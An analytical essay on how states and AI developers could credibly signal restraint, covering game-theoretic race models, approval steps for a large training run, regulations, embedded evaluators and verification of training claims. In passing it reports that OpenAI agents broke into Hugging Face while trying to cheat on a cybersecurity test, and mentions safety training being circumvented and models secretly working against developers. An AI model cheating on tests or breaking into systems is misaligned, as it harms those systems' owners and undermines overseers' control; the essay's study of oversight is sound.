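With tied hands, the leading state loses *m* only if it uses its power against the rival. An aggressive state keeps a promise not to do so if and only if $V_D \le m$. When this condition holds, both types make the promise and keep it, so the rival can rely on it without knowing which type it faces. Tied hands could also separate the types in Patell and Guest's game, but only if an aggressive state would rather fight an early war than hold decisive power without using it.

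It is not obvious who would impose such a large penalty. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the state that broke it, but a dominant state might no longer care about those dealings. It would still have to rule as a tyrant when it could have been rich and admired, but Patell and Guest doubt that this loss would be enough by itself to deter it.

Somebody also has to notice the breach. If *q* is the probability of detection, *K* the penalty and *G* the gain from breaking the promise, the promise holds only if

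$$qK > G.$$

Suppose a developer has promised to have its next model tested before release, and would gain 300 by skipping the test. The last column of the table is based on an assumed 2% chance that an honest developer is wrongly found in breach.

| Chance of detecting a breach | Penalty must exceed | Honest developer's expected loss from false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,000 | 60 |
| 50% | 600 | 12 |
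| 95% | About 316 | About 6 |

Large penalties can in principle make up for poor detection, but false alarms would impose them on honest developers too. If the chance of detection were 10%, an honest developer that gains only 100 from being believed would lose more than half of that gain to false alarms. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so the largest penalties may be impossible to collect. Better detection lets a regulator set penalties low enough that a company can pay them and an honest developer can afford the risk of a false alarm.

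The condition also assumes that detection always leads to punishment. If inspectors detected 95% of breaches but there were only a 20% chance that anyone would punish a detected breach, the effective probability of punishment would be 19%, and the penalty would have to exceed about 1,580. For a state with decisive power, the chance of punishment might be close to zero however good the inspectors were. Breaches therefore have to be detected while other states can still respond.

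Poor detection is dangerous even when nobody breaks a promise. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) models states that can shift the balance of power by investing in weapons. If rivals can see every investment, peace prevails, because the threat of a preventive war deters the investments that would provoke one. If states can hide their investments, rivals may attack without conclusive evidence that an investment was made. Delaney also thinks more shared knowledge would probably reduce the risk of war over AI, but warns that a country could be alarmed by what it learns about its adversary.

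### Escrow and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest's version of a reducible cost is escrow. A third party already holds the assets that a dominant state would forfeit, so nobody has to take them from it. The assets would still have to be worth more than $V_D$.

One difficulty with placing assets with a custodian is deciding when to return them. If the custodian returned them on a fixed date, an aggressive state could wait until then and attack. The custodian could instead hold them until well after the United States had reached a given level of AI, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate. Alternatively, the United States could keep some of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet. It would not need them back, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach.

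The size of the deposit is also a problem, because it might matter less as the economy grew. Chips seem especially vulnerable, since a country with powerful AI could presumably make many more of them. Patell and Guest speculate about depositing things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts, or increasing the deposit over time. A dominant state might also take its assets back by force. But if the custodian would destroy them at the first sign of an attack, the state would have to strike the custodian and the rival at the same time.

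A penalty could also take effect automatically, for instance by cutting the power to important American military data centres when sensors detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a roughly similar rule. If a party reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But an adversary could try to trigger a penalty like the power cut by faking evidence of an attack. The larger the penalty, the more certain the United States would have to be that nobody could trigger it falsely.

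### Taking the option away

A state could instead make itself unable to dominate others, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. If the guarantee worked, a later change of leaders would not matter. States have limited their own future strength before. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) notes that they often create demilitarised zones, which make a surprise attack harder, or abandon weapons programmes to avoid a preventive war.

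It is very hard to prove that an AI system lacks an ability, whereas troops in a demilitarised zone are easy to see. The United States could try to remove its systems' ability to design decisive weapons, or train them to refuse such requests even from its own government. But users have often got models to do things that developers had trained them to refuse, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo that training. Rivals would need to know that every American system they had heard of was harmless and that no secret systems existed.

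Even a truly harmless system could contribute to ordinary science that someone else turns into a weapon. It could also help build a successor without its limits. Patell and Guest consider AI systems that would help build only successors with the same guarantees. This approach might be worse than the problem it solves, because developers want to be able to correct an AI system's goals after a mistake, and the same method could lock in malicious goals.

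Weapons could have built-in limits on their use. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression. Its owner might fake an attack to unlock it, or an enemy might hide a real attack to keep it locked. A missile that disabled itself in a particular country's airspace would be harder to fool, because it would only need to detect its location. Either kind would reassure rivals only if most of the arsenal had such limits and rivals could check that nobody was building unrestricted replacements.

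### How much doubt a rival can live with

All of this assumes the hardest case, in which rivals are sure that decisive power is possible, that the United States will get it and that it will want to use it. A rival with doubts needs less reassurance. In Patell and Guest's game, it holds off if the probability *p* that the leading state will use its power against it is small enough:

$$p \le \frac{c}{V_B}.$$

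The formula shows how little risk a rival can tolerate that a government's type will change. If losing its sovereignty would be 20 times as bad as a war, the rival will attack once it sees more than a 5% chance that a restrained government will turn aggressive. The paper applies the formula to tied-hands promises, but it fits those badly because a penalty larger than $V_D$ deters an aggressive government as well. A change of type then matters only if the new government wants domination more than the penalty allows for. The formula better fits signals that only show who is in office today.

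A signal that only partly reassures a rival can still prevent an attack. In an invented example, a rival sees a 30% chance that decisive power is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 40% chance that the United States would abuse that power. The combined risk is 6%, so a rival that tolerates at most 5% attacks. If a modest signal lowers the chance of abuse to 30%, the risk falls to 4.5% and the rival waits. A rival also tolerates more risk when it expects war to be more destructive. If it expected a nuclear war to be half as bad as losing its sovereignty, it would tolerate a risk of up to 50%.

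There are good reasons to doubt that decisive power is possible. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against AI far more capable than people. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out that even a state with AI-designed "wonder weapons" would face constraints in turning military strength into the political results it wants. Delaney is less sceptical and puts the chance that a country alone with superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage above 50%, though a reader who had also looked into the question replied that it was below 10%.

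The size of the lead also matters. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, China is unlikely to lose its standing if its AI stays nearly as good as America's. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects progress to come in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment would bring total dominance. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, as a baseline for further measures. Most reports he had seen suggested that Chinese experts did not expect a sudden, profound disadvantage. But he wrote in February 2026, before Amodei warned that AI was now speeding up its own development.

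Rivals act on their beliefs, even when those beliefs are wrong. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research, but think war would become more likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A modest signal would probably stop working at about that point, because the rival would no longer doubt that decisive power was possible. American leaders are not encouraging such doubts. In September, President Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

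The advantage might also be temporary, in which case a promise needs to last only until the rival catches up. For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest combining several weak measures:

- Diplomats could keep repeating assurances, which would also show whether American aims were changing.
- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave.
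- The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint.
- Congress could demand fuller reports on secret weapons programmes and a say before any first strike.

Such laws would need careful wording. A 2014 bill that Congress never passed would have required consultation for combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might be over in an hour and involve no soldiers. A new rule about secret AI weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were coming.

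These layers add less protection if they would fail together. If three safeguards each had an independent 50% chance of stopping an attack, only one attempt in eight would get past all of them. But a president determined to use decisive power might replace the cautious officials, order a new model specification and bypass Congress in the same week. Safeguards controlled by different people, some of them abroad, therefore protect better than a larger number controlled by one government.

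### When racing endangers everyone

In Patell and Guest's game, only war or a penalty can make ambition expensive. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add the danger that nobody will be able to control the AI. Their model, from researchers at KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and other institutions, has two states that each either race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. It has four parameters:

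- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and the loser of a safe race gets 1 − *W*.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, falls on both states and can be greater than the value of winning.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how far luck, rather than the head start, decides who wins.

If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, so its safety level *s* is 0.85. If a pausing state wins, there is none. Racing gives a state a boost of $B = (1-s)/\sigma$ over a pausing rival. With σ at 0.1, this raises its chance of beating an equally capable state from 50% to 82%. If *P* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, a state will pause alongside a pausing rival when

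$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})\,P - 1,$$

and will pause even if its rival races when

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B}-1)\,P - 1.$$

For two evenly matched states, these formulas give the following thresholds for *C*.

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
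| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if they judge losing control to be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. If they judge it more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does, which is Safe Harmony. Between these thresholds is Trust, where each state wants to pause if the other will, like the two hunters who would both rather hunt stag. Signals matter most in Trust. They only have to convince each state that the other is pausing, not outweigh the whole prize, because fear of losing control already offsets much of it.

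In the fourth world, Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. With *W* at 1, σ at 0.1 and a head start of 0.3, the leader pauses at any positive *C*, but the laggard pauses only if *C* is at least 3.9. A larger head start raises the laggard's threshold slightly. A column in The New Indian Express uses the model to criticise Amodei's September proposals, arguing that Subversion ends when the laggard fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. That follows from the formulas, although a laggard with fewer chips is also less likely to win. The column also observes that a leader who says the winner takes everything is setting *W* to its maximum, which leaves the least room for a pause.

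The same fear can reduce the penalty needed to back a promise. Suppose the developer that would gain 300 by skipping a test believed that an untested release had a 15% chance of causing a disaster that would cost it 1,000. Its expected gain would fall to 0.85 × 300 − 0.15 × 1,000 = 105, and at 95% detection a penalty of about 111 would be enough. But this works only while the danger lies ahead. A state that already had decisive power and was sure it controlled the AI would not have this reason to hold back.

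Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising and that a pause may therefore be closer than people assume. Much of their evidence consists of open letters, polls and government initiatives from 2023 and 2024, and two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. The model has only one round of choices, and both states face the same known *C*. If one government thinks the danger is a hoax, it will estimate *C* at close to zero and race.

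Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, replace the single round with a model in which two companies can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits grows as the leading AI model gets further ahead of that research. When the risk is low, the companies always race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the companies keep pace with safety research without government enforcement. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last.

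When two companies are level with each other and with safety research, keeping pace with that research is more profitable than racing only if the effective risk of disaster exceeds $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, where *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of top development speed and $\alpha-\beta$ is the rate at which profits grow when both race. If profits would grow by 40% a year and safety research moved at half of top speed, the risk would have to be above 20% a year. A company would have to believe that such a high risk was real, so shared danger may not restrain developers until it is extreme.

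Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new models until release. The longer a company can hide a model, the larger the lead it can build before its rival can respond.

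## Approval steps before, during and after a training run

A company that can hide a new model until release can also hide that it broke its promises while building it. If the company needed approval at set points along the way, outsiders could judge its conduct sooner. An approval step is a point at which development may not go on until a named person or body has agreed, with a record that others can see. It has four parts:

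- a trigger, such as a training run reaching a certain number of FLOP, that settles when the developer has to ask;
- an approver, named in advance, who is able to refuse;
- a record of the decision and the evidence for it, fixed at the time;
- an audience outside the company that can see at least the decision.

A safety committee that can veto a launch and keeps honest minutes may well prevent accidents, but outsiders who never hear of its decisions can't distinguish it from a committee that approves everything. A duty to notify a regulator has the opposite weakness, because someone outside learns of the run but nobody has to approve it.

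The record has to be written when the decision is made, because a company under investigation has a strong incentive to make its account of what it knew look better. If the company gave an outsider a cryptographic fingerprint of the record on the same day, the outsider could use it to detect any later change.

### When an approval is informative

An approval is a believable signal only if a reckless developer would find it harder to get than a careful one. Delay can make it harder, as in Spence's model, when the careful developer already has its test results and the reckless one would have to start testing.

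A refusal is more informative than an approval, because it shows that the approver is willing to say no. But refusals may be rare even under a strict approver, since a developer that expects one will fix the problem before it asks. There are also very few frontier training runs. An approver who refuses 5% of requests will approve 40 in a row about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰), so 40 straight approvals don't show that the approver approves everything. Outsiders would learn more quickly from smaller setbacks, such as requests that the approver sent back for more tests or granted with conditions.

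Liability works more like a warranty. In an invented example, an executive must certify that staff completed the promised tests, and the company owes 500 if the certificate is false. A careful company has a 1% chance of paying through an honest mistake, while a reckless one that skipped the tests has a 20% chance. On average, signing costs the careful company 5 and the reckless one 100. If the approval is worth 50 to each, only the careful company signs. The reckless company could also run the tests and then sign, which would be just as good for everyone else.

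Outside reviewers sometimes criticise developers publicly. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, the wording of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Such public criticism makes METR's favourable findings more believable, but as a reviewer METR had no power to stop anything.

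An approval step is a formality if development goes ahead whatever the approver does. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) finds this weakness in a proposed framework that would make developers submit models to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. If a missed deadline instead blocked release, the government would be under pressure to hire enough testers, but an understaffed agency could hold up a safe model for months.

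### A run of 10²⁷ FLOP

Suppose that a developer plans a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 100,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. The run will take

$$\frac{10^{27}}{10^{5}\times 10^{15}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 116\ \text{days}.$$

The developer could need approval at four stages.

| Stage | What the approver decides | What goes into the record | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
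| Declaration, before day 1 | Whether a run of this size may start with the current safeguards | Planned FLOP, chips and site; the test plan; the results that would stop the run | The approximate size, the dates and the approver's name |
| Checkpoints at 25%, 50% and 75% of the FLOP (days 29, 58 and 87) | Whether to continue, add protections or stop | FLOP used so far, a fingerprint of the saved weights, test results | The decision, its date and any conditions |
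| Internal use, after day 116 and any further training | Whether staff and AI agents may use the model, and for what | Tests of the finished model, limits on access, the monitoring plan | The decision and the permitted kinds of use |
| Release | Whether customers may use the model | The safety report, outside testers' findings, a fingerprint of the released weights | The report, and confirmation that the released model is the approved one |

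The declaration matters because it defines a bad result before anyone has much to lose. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the whole run costs about $556 million. By day 87, the developer has spent $417 million and badly wants to finish. A stopping rule set before day 1 is harder to dismiss than a tester's worry about a nearly complete model.

If the developer stopped all its chips for three days at each checkpoint, it would lose $43 million and nine days. The delay is about 8% of the run, or a tenth of a three-month lead over a competitor. The developer could avoid these losses by testing a saved copy while the run continued. But the run would add 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three days, so the testers would always be assessing a less capable model than the one in the data centre. Testing a copy may be nearly as safe as pausing if the developer would stop the run after a bad result. It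 is a much weaker costly signal, though, because a reckless developer would give up almost nothing by allowing the tests.

Approval for internal use has to be separate from approval for release because a model can do harm before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test were internal, so an approval required only at release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

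FLOP are an imperfect trigger for approval, since a developer with better methods can build a more dangerous model with less computation. A developer could also stay below a threshold by splitting one run into two or by starting from an existing model. Counting the FLOP used to train a model's ancestors would address the splitting. Better methods are harder to account for, so FLOP should probably determine only when a developer must seek approval, and test results should determine whether it is granted. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, can also change its behaviour a great deal, so a large reinforcement learning run needs its own declaration.

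### What existing rules cover

The example run would pass the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 28 hours and California's threshold of 10²⁶ before the end of day 12. The developer would not need government approval at either point.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering the declaration. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP or of learning that it will, and anyone planning a run of 10²⁷ FLOP knows in advance that it will pass that threshold. The developer must also document the training process, including the computation and time it took, and give the documents to the Commission's AI Office on request. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover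 or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer may proceed unless the Commission intervenes. The public can see a list of the models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk, but not the documents. The Act governs models that developers place on the European market, so most of it may not apply to a model that an American company uses only internally.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they review risks before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the public doesn't see these. The law leaves approval of both release and internal use to the company. A violation can cost up to $1 million, and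 the example run costs that much every five hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, instead of California's usual 15 days.

A state can also sue, though a lawsuit comes after the harm. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If courts award large damages in such cases, companies may take more care over what they sign.

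The Chinese government can refuse to let a company launch a public chatbot. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. In practice, large chatbots have to register before they launch. The authorities publish lists of registered services, but not the applications they turned down or their reasons. The rules cover the legality of training data, but they exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they don't require approval for a training run. Much of the assessment concerns forbidden content, including political content, so passing it is little evidence of whether a model could carry out a cyberattack.

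The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers training as well as release. Infosecurity Magazine lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, and that keep them from hacking other systems.
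2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes the problems.

None of the accord's layers is an approval step. The text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* contains no trigger that would stop a training run and gives nobody the right to refuse one. It says the layers will give the public confidence, but the reports go to the board. According to Business Standard, the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both comply with audits of very different quality. The accord creates no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding.

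An executive order of 2 June also set up a federal review of new models before release. Participation is voluntary, and release doesn't depend on the government's approval (WilmerHale, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August the White House had no plans to publish the criteria and would share them only with a select group of companies (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Smaller developers complained (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026), and in September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

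The government has reason to keep some tests secret, because a developer who had seen the questions could train a model to pass them. This doesn't justify hiding what the government tests for or what happens when a model fails. If outsiders don't know the standard, they can't learn anything from a company meeting it.

| Rule | Does it reach training? | Can anyone outside the company refuse? | What does the public see? |
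|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, through notification and documents | Not in advance; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | A list of models |
| California's SB 53 | Indirectly, through internal use | No | The framework and a report at release |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much as in California | No | Much as in California |
| China's filing rules | Training data only | Yes, before a public launch | Services that passed |
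| White House Accord | Yes | No | Whatever the company or evaluator publishes |
| US review before release | No | No | Very little |

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, would provide for federal oversight of AI development as well as deployment. Amodei's November outline for a law includes mandatory testing, audits and embedded evaluators.

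### The order against Claude Fable 5

The US government's clearest refusal in 2026 came from outside this framework. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government sent a letter, received on 12 June, ordering the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply.

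Officials have confirmed the main facts. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Geo News, *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models*, 2026). Four days later, the department lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick posted that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026).

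The reason for the order is less certain. Anthropic said the letter contained no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. CNN learned that Amazon had found the method and that the government believed it gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Outsiders couldn't judge between the two accounts without seeing the evidence.

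National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Unlike the voluntary review, the controls gave the approver real power to refuse. But no rule had specified to Anthropic what would trigger a refusal, and the company had already let the government help test the safeguards before launch. When the controls ended, the public did not learn what had changed, so the approval could mean either that Anthropic had made Fable safer or that officials had decided the original worry was exaggerated.

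The episode also supports the objection that a government could use approval steps to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon at the time, though this doesn't show that the order was a reprisal. Anthropic asked for a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts, and did not conclude that governments should have no power to block a model. A published trigger and a written reason would protect developers as well as the public, since a court could check the reason against the trigger.

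### What embedded evaluators are for

If governments can't observe a training run and companies approve their own runs, someone else has to report what happened. In September, Anthropic promised employee-like access to outside assessors called embedded evaluators. Amodei tasked them with checking whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping assess the training process as well as finished models. Altman soon made a similar pledge for OpenAI.

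OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints before deployment. But a visiting tester sees the checkpoint the company supplies, on a date the company chooses. An embedded evaluator could learn that staff had tested another checkpoint first and disliked the result, or confirm the original start date of a training run that the company says it delayed.

She can't approve or refuse a run, but she can confirm whether the person who could refuse it had the evidence and whether anyone overruled them. For the 116-day run, she could publish one line at each checkpoint stating that the developer had completed the tests it declared, and whether the results met the stopping rule. This would reveal hardly any trade secrets.

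Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent. In the United States, regulators have long placed resident examiners inside the largest banks, because a bank knows its own risks better than outsiders do. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect. The differences are large. Banks must admit examiners by law and can't choose them. National banks pay for their supervision through compulsory fees and can't end it to save money or escape criticism. Regulators can also order a bank to change its conduct, but they keep most of their findings confidential.

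AI evaluators are in nearly the reverse position, since they can publish but can't give orders. Publishing may work better as a signal than giving orders, because outsiders can see it. Even the legal power to give orders doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed in time. The Federal Reserve's review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough.

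### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

Anthropic and OpenAI both said in September that evaluators should control their own findings. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that trade secrets would leak. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have shifted.

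A week later Anthropic announced terms with METR that meet much of the pledge. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

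Other evaluators have weaker terms. In Anthropic's lowest tier of access, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report on those terms. An evaluator in the middle tier sees more and can publish without approval, apart from redactions. Only METR has reached the top tier. The tiers let evaluators earn trust, but they also give them a reason to please Anthropic, which decides whether to promote them.

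OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out most of the terms.

| Evaluator | What it assesses | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
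| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; it can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

These projects are useful, and METR's extends to training itself. But Mowshowitz notes that none of the four organisations has been assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task in Amodei's description. Outsiders would not learn from these reports, except by luck, whether OpenAI had respected a stopping rule. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluation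 team.

Some of the publication rules are better than the critics suggest. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These rules are an improvement on 2025, when METR reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for an open model, gpt-oss, under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to post its account (METR, 2025).

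OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which asks only for independent assessments, and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired see the agreements as a retreat from that promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" as he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three for sharing information improperly during outside safety work. The firings, fair or not, may make current employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

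### Independence, money and leaks

Companies choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back, which can influence a report even if nobody edits it. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face incident together, stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's feedback had not led them to remove anything important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A law requiring companies to admit evaluators would remove much of this pressure, as would a rule that an evaluator, once admitted, stays for several years.

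Payment creates a similar problem. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund this work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own requirements for evaluators, which, as Clubic lists them, include financial independence from the company. It also conflicts with an open letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, in which evaluators asked that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

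Anthropic has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Evaluators would then not depend directly on developers for funding, but charitable funding may not cover teams at every frontier developer. A compulsory levy on all frontier developers, distributed by a separate body, would be similar to how national banks pay for supervision. It would prevent any company from raising or cutting an evaluator's funding based on how strict the evaluator was.

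Companies have good reason to worry about leaks. METR reported two notable security incidents of its own in 2026, and in one of them attackers stole a key for accessing public models. Evaluators may also work for several competitors. At Anthropic, the METR team may not share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Reuters reports that companies have discussed banning evaluators from working inside two companies at once and having company staff watch evaluators as they work. The ban seems reasonable, but observers would do more harm because an employee is unlikely to tell an evaluator about a broken safety rule while company staff are watching. METR has asked for private interviews partly for this reason.

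### Whether six people are enough

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Large banks get whole teams of examiners who draw on decades of established practice, while METR's six people must also design their own tests.

Krell is right about the volume of material. Six people spending ten minutes on each of the 141,000 test runs that Anthropic searched in July would need about 490 eight-hour days. The Hugging Face investigators had the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly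 worse than a human researcher's.

Evaluators don't need to read everything, though. If a problem affects one run in 100, a random sample of 300 runs will very probably include it, by the same arithmetic as for repeated attacks on a model. Six people can read that many in about a day. If the problem affects one run in 10,000, they need about 30,000 runs, which would take them more than a hundred working days. A small team can therefore find common failures but will probably miss rare ones, which may be the most dangerous in frontier AI. Evaluators also can't rely on the sample if the company chooses it or leaves something out, a problem that the missing Hugging Face transcripts nearly caused.

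A broken approval step should be easier to find than a rare failure in a model. In the example run, an evaluator would have six decisions to examine: the declaration, three checkpoints, internal use and release. Six people could do that thoroughly if the developer's records describe the run that actually took place.

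## Checking that a declared training run was what it claimed to be

The developer writes those records itself, so somebody has to compare them with what its chips did. Researchers call the party that makes a claim about its AI work the prover and the party that checks the claim the verifier. For the 116-day run, the prover is the developer, and the verifier could be a regulator, an embedded evaluator or another government. Five claims are worth proving:

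- The run used no more than the declared 10²⁷ FLOP.
- Staff trained the model on the declared data and on no other data.
- They followed the declared method, including the code, the settings and the order of the stages.
- The run produced the same weights that evaluators later tested.
- Training stopped for as long as the approver required.

All five concern past conduct, but "no more than" and "no other data" mean that certain things did not happen, and even a tidy record can't show this by itself because something may be missing from it. A verifier could repeat the whole run, but a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them together.

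### Repeating part of the run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed repeating only a sample. They wanted to settle who had trained a stolen model, and to check work that a company had handed out to computers it didn't trust. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, adapted the idea to show a regulator which data had gone into a model. The check works like this:

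1. Before training, the prover gives the verifier hashes of the data and code. A hash is a cryptographic fingerprint: a short code computed from a file, which changes completely if anyone alters the file.
2. During training, the prover saves checkpoints and hands over a hash of each. The checkpoints cut the run into segments, and each segment starts from the weights on which the previous one ended.
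3. Once it has the hashes, the verifier picks segments at random.
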